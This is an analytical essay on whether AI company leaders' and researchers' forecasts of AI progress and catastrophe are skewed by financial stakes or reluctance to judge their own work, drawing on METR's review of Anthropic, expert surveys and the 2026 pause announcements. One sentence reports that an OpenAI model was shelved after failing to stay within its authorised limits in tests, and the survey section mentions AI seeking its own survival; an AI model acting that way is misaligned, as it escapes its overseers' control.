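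Amodei sounded more certain on some occasions than others that AI would soon surpass people. At Davos in January 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Two months later, in the talk at the Council, he said with 70 or 80% confidence that AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer within two, three or "maybe four" years. Four years would be 2029, so someone who heard only the Davos forecast would think him both more certain and more optimistic.

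When Amodei spoke at Davos, the end of 2027 was three years away. Todd derived the ratio from much shorter promises, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones. If it does, AI would reach this level between about 2028 and 2034.

In a January 2025 blog post, which NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* identifies as "Reflections", Altman wrote that the first agents might start work that year and "materially change the output of companies". The prediction that agents might start work is almost impossible to disprove, since it is only about what may happen, and one useful agent at one firm might be enough to fulfil it. The prediction about company output is stricter, and Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that it did not come true.

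Musk's forecasts about cars are easier to judge because he made so many. A small constant chance per year can excuse someone who keeps predicting human-level AI in about 20 years, but it is a poor excuse for repeated forecasts of one year. If full self-driving had really had an even chance of arriving each year, the chance of ten misses in a row would have been

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

Musk must have either badly misjudged the chance or learned very little from each miss. But it would be unfair to judge other leaders by his record, and Todd's more favourable estimate doesn't cover cars.

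Hassabis's range extends to 2035, so his forecast will remain unresolved for years. He and Amodei had similar reasons to be optimistic, and both could see unreleased models, but Hassabis's range ends eight years after 2027, the year Amodei gave.

AI company leaders have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks the industry has clearly been right that AI would improve very quickly, but he sees little sign of the economic growth, job losses and changes to daily life that the industry also predicted. Altman's forecast depended on companies reorganising their work around agents, which an AI company can't observe in its own laboratory.

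### Companies that mark their own work

Some forecasts look successful because the company that set the target also decides whether the target has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days.

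OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives less flattering figures. It estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. This doesn't contradict the September announcement, because these agents worked alone and an intern has a supervisor. But few people who saw only the October figures would guess that OpenAI had already passed a milestone involving tasks of several days.

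An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring made up 60% of the tasks and the other two kinds 20% each, the average would be 59%. If monitoring made up 20% and the others 40% each, the average would be 40%. A company could therefore report a large improvement after changing the mix, even if its agents had not improved.

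Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings behind these figures. A model might give too much credit to work by models like itself. AI models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but they were predicting test scores, which is quite different from deciding who led a project. Independent raters could check a random sample of the projects without seeing the models' ratings.

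Surveys of staff aren't much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects its AI to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause of the speedup, rather than something like extra computing power.

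Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI). Anthropic then let METR examine the claim for 11 weeks. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

METR thought progress was faster than Anthropic did. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

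The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026), Anthropic also stopped METR from assessing how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap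 for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reply is plausible, but as he acknowledges, it would also suit a company that wanted to keep a commercial advantage.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This may be a large exaggeration, like the gains METR's programmers had imagined in its 2025 trial. But it isn't necessarily inconsistent with a doubling of the company's pace. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, then

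$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

An overall speed-up of 1.9 requires *f* to be about 52%. The other 48% might be spent waiting for experiments to finish, for example, which faster programming would not shorten. A reader of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that if half of a researcher's time goes on necessary work other than coding, faster coding can at most double her useful output.

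Anthropic changed its position on the threshold soon after METR reported. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had said in a document published a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's direction.

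Self-interest could explain either answer. Anthropic had a reason to deny meeting the threshold, because meeting it obliges the company to take expensive security measures. But rapid progress attracts investors, and the company sold its shares to the public nine days after the announcement, so it also had a reason to say it had met the threshold. METR's finding, published five days before the announcement, better explains the change. Cotra, writing before the announcement, had read that finding as showing that Anthropic was already past the threshold.

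### What would self-interest predict?

Money alone doesn't seem to determine leaders' forecasts, because leaders of similar businesses make different ones. Hassabis might be more cautious because Google has huge advertising profits and doesn't depend on investors who believe in AGI. But Meta also has huge advertising profits, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called superintelligence "in sight".

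Zuckerberg also complained in July 2026 that AI agents were progressing slowly, which went against his interest in making Meta's spending on AI look worthwhile. Self-interest could still explain the complaint if he wanted to lower expectations or push his staff to work faster, but if it can explain any forecast, it can't be used to predict which forecasts leaders will make.

Yann LeCun is a better test of whether self-interest shapes forecasts. His company is developing an alternative to large language models, so he gains if investors think that language models are a dead end, and he has said they are. However, he would also gain if investors thought his own approach would soon succeed. AI Forecast Ledger records him as putting human-level AI about a decade away, a date unlikely to excite investors. His claims about language models therefore fit his financial interest better than his timeline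 does.

Gizmodo gives two more exceptions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, has compared the hype about AGI to "hypnosis". Both companies sell AI products and may gain more from customers who buy today's products than from customers who wait for something better, which shows how much the predicted direction of bias depends on the details of a business.

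Leaders' interests may still affect their forecasts. Leaders who are raising money to build AGI with current methods usually predict early dates, and all the forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Musk that have been settled missed in the direction that helped their companies. This pattern supports the claim that interests affect these leaders' forecasts, but it is too inconsistent to support the same claim about everyone in the industry.

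### Are the warnings marketing?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. This seems to go against his financial interest, since Anthropic makes money by selling better models. Critics reply that such a warning also advertises the product, because anything powerful enough to threaten humanity must be worth buying.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI companies, writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down gave its developers "essentially free publicity" by insisting that AGI was near. A company can benefit from such warnings even when it believes them, or when they come from someone else.

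The strongest reply is that companies have put themselves at a disadvantage by acting on some of their warnings. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November Amodei published a second part to his September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its main announcement, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei called the delay very substantial given that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart"; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

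Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei thinks this probably lost it much of its lead of several months. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

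Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay cost much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough to begin. The company had also released new models in September and November, so its commercial products arrived on time. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The article concedes that this proves little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day, but the rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as expensive.

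The same article contains good evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told investors in October that it was postponing pretraining "for more than a month", and listed the delay among the risks to its business. A false statement to investors can lead to legal penalties, and even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

Even a real delay can serve the company's own interests. One of the main purposes of this delay was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A company would want to protect them even if it thought AI was harmless, since a thief could use its most valuable product without paying to develop it. Delaying to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) is somewhat better evidence that the company is concerned about harm, although customers want reliable models too. UA.News also reports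 that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the delay set the company back less.

Another of Anthropic's new rules could hinder the company more. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research on making models more capable. METR found that three internal models had finished training between July and October. If a new one arrived every six weeks, Anthropic's researchers would be without their best model a third of the time. But safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

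Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. A law that slowed everyone equally would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, and might help it keep its position. That is a reason to examine the law's details, but someone sincerely worried about the danger would also ask for such a law, because stopping alone would not remove the danger from other companies.

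Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. This seems fairer than calling every warning an advertisement. The sacrifices make it likely that Anthropic's leaders believe at least part of what they say about danger.

These delays don't make the leaders' dates more accurate, because a person who is sincerely wrong about when AI will surpass people might accept the same delays as one who is right. The delay may also become an excuse for a missed forecast. If 2027 ends without the systems Amodei described at Davos, a six-week pause can explain a miss of a few months, but not of several years.

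### Separating money from inside information

A financial stake and inside information could each lead AI company leaders to forecast early dates, so their forecasts alone can't show which is responsible. One way to separate the two is to look at people who have the information but not the stake. METR's researchers were close to this position at Anthropic, and what they saw led them to a higher estimate of its pace than the company had published in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that their finding fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about AI speeding up research, and that it led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. The companies' statements about this speedup therefore seem to have reflected some real inside information.

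Former employees are another possible comparison, particularly those who gave up shares to leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did. But people who resign with a public warning were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, so their forecasts would need to be compared with what they expected before joining.

Another test is to ask insiders about things they can see directly. Better information should make them most accurate about their own company over the next few months, while a financial stake would bias their answers whenever investors are listening. Amodei's claims about code at Anthropic fail this test, because he was too optimistic about the next six months and then overstated what had already happened. By contrast, Anthropic's formal statement in August was more cautious than METR's estimate.

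The difference may come from how each statement was made. The Redwood author trusts specific claims in Anthropic's technical documents, where more people check the wording, but has little trust in what Amodei says in interviews. A reader who does the same would give much less weight to a date a chief executive mentions at a conference than to a figure in the same company's prospectus, even if both came out in the same month.

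Inside information is also less useful for longer-range forecasts. Seeing a model six months before the public helps a lot in predicting what AI will do next year, but much less in predicting whether a milestone will be reached in 2027 or 2035, because nobody at any company has seen the models of 2030.

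## Whether researchers are reluctant to judge their own work wrong

Reluctance to think badly of one's own work should mostly affect forecasts of harm, whereas a financial stake in AI should mostly make forecasts of its arrival too early. The hypothesis is that people whose income and self-respect depend on building AI will rate its dangers as less likely than they would with the same evidence and nothing at stake, or will treat those dangers as someone else's responsibility.

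### How people excuse their work

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards. The table applies five of these mechanisms to an imaginary AI researcher.

| Mechanism | What she might tell herself | Effect on her forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | AI will cure diseases, so the risk is worth taking | None |
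| Advantageous comparison | A less careful company would do this worse | None |
| Displacement of responsibility | My employer and the government make these decisions | None |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Thousands of people work on this, and my part is tiny | None |
| Distortion of consequences | AI will never be powerful enough to do much harm | Too low |

Four of these excuses would let a researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still go to work with a clear conscience. They might make her forecast more honest, because someone with a good excuse has less need to deny the danger. So evidence that researchers make excuses is not evidence that their estimates of the risk are too low.

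Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes something closer to distortion in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. For decades AI researchers had rejected philosophers' claims that human-level AI was impossible, but when people began to worry about its dangers, Russell noticed some researchers making the same claim. Others said it was too early to worry, or that nobody can control research.

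If Russell is right that this was denial, it would have led those researchers to predict human-level AI later than they should have. But he inferred his colleagues' motives from their arguments, and in 2019 many people thought human-level AI was far away for ordinary technical reasons.

Attachment to their work could also lead researchers to exaggerate the danger. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that there is "something very seductive" about writing a program and seeing it come to life. He thinks this leads AI researchers to expect limitless progress, including catastrophic progress. Lin has no measurements either, but his explanation is about as plausible as Russell's. If pride makes some researchers too frightened and guilt makes others too calm, the two errors could cancel out in a survey average.

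### What insiders say about themselves

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has said that he knew the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, and had read Russell's book, but didn't take them seriously until after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he wrote that the reason was partly psychological, because researchers want to feel good about their work and so find it easy to ignore the harm it might do.

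Hinton's regrets are less clearly an admission of bias. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Someone could use that excuse without having underestimated the danger. He also said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but worried about how it would turn out.

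Both men changed their minds at about the time that language models improved dramatically, so new evidence could explain the change even if neither had been in denial before. Bengio may be right about his motives, but he can't check what he would have believed with nothing at stake. We also hear mostly from people who changed their minds, since a researcher who considered the arguments in 2015 and rejected them for good reasons has no past bias to admit.

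Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear to him in private.

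If this is true, these people have noticed the danger and are playing it down in public, rather than being in denial about it. Their signed statements would then be biased towards reassurance, and an anonymous survey would come closer to what they think. Their playing it down would also count against the idea that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, at least for these people.

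However, Coxon's claim is second-hand, and nobody else can check who said what. People tend to share their fears with a colleague who is already afraid, so he may have heard more fears than most employees would. Some staff also don't soften their words. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

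A larger set of interviews has the same weakness. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, and those who worked on safety or had something to say were the most likely to agree.

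Such accounts show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common that worry is. If only 2% of a company's 3,000 employees expect a catastrophe, that is still 60 people, more than enough for a series of interviews.

### How much risk researchers report

Surveys provide better evidence on this point. In ESPAI, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

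The median overstates how much opinion changed. Most people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps when the share giving 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was about 47% across the three versions, judging by the figures Grace and colleagues give for each. An increase of four or five percentage points in that share was therefore enough to double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

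Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Every respondent in 2023 also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, a mean of 9%. When researchers were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%. If anything, the direct question should have produced the lower figure, because the other question told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. People dividing 100% among five outcomes may feel obliged to give each one some probability, whereas the direct question gave them no other outcomes to weigh extinction against.

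Another version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the estimates should have been no higher. But 51% of those asked gave it a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for disasters from AI in general. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a specific scenario can make a disaster seem more likely.

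We need a comparison to judge whether any of these figures is too low. The table's figures for the 2022 tournament are medians quoted by Grace and colleagues. The figure for a Harvard audience comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the one for American adults comes from a YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

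| Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2024 | The same | 10% |
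| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same | About 50% |
| American adults, October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% call it somewhat or very likely |

The fairest comparison is between the tournament groups, because they answered the same question. The AI experts' figure was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', whereas it should have been lower if working on AI made people play down its dangers. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI, however. The experts on nuclear and biological risks, who gave 2% to the AI experts' 3%, are a better comparison in one respect, since they study catastrophes and have no AI careers to protect.

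This is some evidence against the hypothesis, but the groups were small. The 95% interval for the AI experts is 0.49% to 10%, so their true figure could be well above or well below that of the other specialists. People who spend months in a tournament about human extinction may also take the subject more seriously than their colleagues.

In the Harvard audience, people without careers in AI gave a figure ten times the researchers' median, which seems to support the hypothesis. But they had chosen to attend an event about AI wiping out humanity, and most answered before hearing any of it. The study attributes the gap partly to this self-selection.

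The poll of American adults is harder still to compare with ESPAI, because "somewhat likely" isn't a percentage. Even percentages from the public can be nearly meaningless for rare events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the organisers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when it included examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

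### Comparisons among researchers

The hypothesis also predicts that researchers with more invested in AI will report less risk. In ESPAI, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in industry as in academia and varied little with seniority. A professor with thirty years of papers has more to lose than a student from concluding that the field is dangerous, so a strong effect should have shown up. A weak effect might not have, and other differences between older and younger researchers could hide it.

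Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, although the published tables differ on how much higher. Careful thought may lead people to revise a comfortable first impression, or people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about the risk.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts has the same ambiguity. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such safety concepts. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

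Ignorance is a simpler explanation than guilt for these experts' lack of concern, since few people read the literature on a problem they have never worked on. But someone who didn't want to feel responsible might avoid that literature, in which case her ignorance would result from the bias. Surveyors could give a random half of such a group a neutral summary of the arguments, then ask everyone about the risk. The results would show how much of the gap comes from lack of information, but not why the experts lacked it.

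In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, which sounds dismissive. This belief is convenient for someone who builds AI, but it may also be true, since some of the public's worries are about robots like those in films. In the same survey, 54% said that one of Russell's main arguments, that advanced AI may give us "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", points at a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

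### Researchers and the public

If researchers play down harm, the public should see more harm in AI than researchers do. The largest survey that allows this comparison is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. It received 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers around the world in summer 2024 and reused some questions from earlier surveys of the British public.

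Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. This gap is consistent with the predicted bias, though the two groups disagreed mainly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public didn't expect one. The two groups were much closer on harm, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three concerns.

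Selection could easily explain the gap in opinion about benefits, because few people choose to spend their careers on a technology they think is useless. Pew Research Center surveys in 2025 found a similar gap. According to Portfolio, 56% of AI experts and 17% of adults in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. We would expect this combination if benefits serve as a moral justification, but an unbiased person would also see both if AI really does have both.

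O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and report that only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the 10% in ESPAI, because a person can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) were counted separately, so up to about 8% of answers may have concerned something like the loss of control that ESPAI asked about.

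The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues contains the most direct evidence on responsibility. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about how other people, including criminals and careless users, use AI. The team sees some sign of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists take responsibility for the research and society for its uses. This resembles Bandura's displacement of responsibility. But two thirds of researchers, more than the team expected, also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. That is hard to reconcile with a general habit of shifting blame, unless respondents were thinking of creators other than themselves.

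Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their employers build the largest data centres, and almost none of these researchers named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. Both results fit the hypothesis. But company researchers were more likely than others to worry about jobs (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%), which are also harms that companies cause. A financial interest in AI doesn't seem to make people play down every kind of harm.

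These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public respondents from one, the surveys took place a year apart, and only 7.6% of the researchers invited took part.

### Why people who expect danger keep working

The high estimates in ESPAI and the public warnings suggest that the field is not simply in denial. But most of the researchers who give these estimates keep building AI, and critics reasonably ask why.

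On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. According to Information Age, the statement says that society may need "the option to buy time" and currently has no way to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

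The letter shows that concern extends beyond a few dissidents. It doesn't include an estimate of how likely its signatories think a disaster is, and signing it didn't commit anyone to stop working. Signing was probably fairly safe for their careers, since some of their bosses signed too. A few people went further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a possible explosion in AI abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

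One explanation is that nobody can slow AI down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe this and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. This may describe their incentives accurately, but it is also a very comfortable view because it leaves the decision to somebody else. Irving thinks that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally.

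Other researchers think their presence helps. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. This can be a strong reason even if the effect is tiny. With 8.3 billion people alive, a safety researcher who lowers the chance of extinction by one thousandth of a percentage point saves, on average,

$$0.00001 \times 8.3\ \text{billion} = 83{,}000\ \text{lives}$$

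But nobody could detect an effect of that size. If her work instead helps her company move faster and raises the risk by the same amount, it causes 83,000 more deaths on average. A researcher who wants to keep her job has a strong incentive to assume that her work lowers the risk, and if she is wrong, she will never observe anything that shows it. Any moral bias could therefore affect her view of her own influence much more than her estimate of the overall risk. Surveys like ESPAI measure only estimates of the overall risk.

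When her interview turned to whether the warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

Many people outside AI research also don't act on such beliefs. In the poll that found most American adults think AI is likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These people don't have AI careers to rationalise. Some may not have meant their answers very seriously, and others may have realised that giving up a chatbot would change nothing. Both explanations could apply to researchers too, though researchers have more influence than chatbot users.

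Not all researchers who expect danger want progress to slow down. In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said faster progress would, and 29% said the current speed would. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may still believe that delay would lead to more deaths by postponing medical advances. That belief would be enough to explain why she keeps working, whether or not her reasoning is good.

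The October 2026 Cybernews poll found more support for slowing down, with 39% of the 103 researchers wanting to slow the development of frontier systems and 16% wanting to suspend it temporarily, according to Playtech. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But the unease isn't new, since 35% of ESPAI's respondents already preferred slower progress in 2023.

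The poll's margin of error, about ten percentage points, is also too large to establish that a majority of researchers now agree. The researchers answered between 1 and 9 October, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown were widely reported, and those with strong feelings about these events may have been more eager to take part. Cybernews also asked which risk would be greatest over the next ten years. The most common answer was misuse by people (38%), ahead of structural effects such as concentrated power (28%) and AI with the wrong goals (20%). Misuse is the risk researchers can most easily blame on others, but it may also be the greatest one.

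### A study that could measure the effect

None of these studies isolates the effect of moral reluctance. They compare people who differ in knowledge, temperament and reasons for entering the field as well as in what they have at stake. A good test would vary only what people have at stake.

The easiest way to test whether researchers lower their estimates of catastrophe to protect their self-respect is an experiment inside a survey. A random half of the respondents would describe how their own work contributes to more capable AI before estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the other half would describe it afterwards. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should give lower estimates. With the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions in 2024, and assuming that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points (a guess), the experiment would probably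 detect a difference of three points or more. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because researchers may already have their own work in mind without the reminder.

Another test would ask the staff of two AI companies, A and B, to estimate the risk from each company's systems. Write *r* with two letters for each average answer, so that *r*<sub>AB</sub> is the risk that A's staff see in B's systems. The average amount by which people favour their own employer is then

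$$m = \frac{(r_{AB} - r_{AA}) + (r_{BA} - r_{BB})}{2}$$

Suppose company A's staff estimate a 4% risk of human extinction from A's systems and 10% from B's, while B's staff estimate 5% from B's and 7% from A's. Both groups think their own company is safer. The formula averages the two differences, (6 + 2)/2, to get 4 percentage points. If B's systems really are more dangerous, the first difference is larger and the second is smaller by the same amount, so the average stays the same. The test therefore works without anyone knowing the true risk, which is a great advantage for an event like extinction.

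People may have joined the company they already thought was safer, which would produce the same result without anyone changing their mind. To rule this out, researchers could survey job applicants before any offers and again a year later, then compare those a company hired with those it narrowly rejected. If estimates fell only among the people hired, that would suggest the job had changed their views. But those people would also have learned things the rejected applicants had not, so the study would need a third group with access to the company but no stake in it, such as outside evaluators.

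Further questions could separate rationalisation from a real lack of influence. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking researchers when they would act on their concerns, as a step towards a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. A researcher who would stop work if half of her colleagues did may be staying because she can't change anything alone. One who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, wants progress to slow down, and still wouldn't stop under any conditions must have another reason for staying.

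## How much weight expert surveys deserve

The organisations that publish and use AI forecasts give different advice on how far a policymaker should change her own estimate when she reads that researchers expect HLMI by 2042.

### How people use the surveys now

80,000 Hours uses forecasts from five groups but doesn't fully trust any of them. Todd's 2025 review for the organization lists each group's strengths and weaknesses. One of the five, Samotsvety, is a team of forecasters with an outstanding record on current events.

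| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | See new systems first; most accurate about recent progress | Selected for optimism; reasons to hype; too optimistic in the past |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Skilled at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Apparently selected for that interest |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI than most forecasters | Even more strongly selected for thinking AI important |
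| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selected | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; answered before ChatGPT |

Todd puts some weight on every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it to take much longer. He is sceptical of the researchers' exact numbers. In 2022, for example, they thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably do it already, they said 2025.

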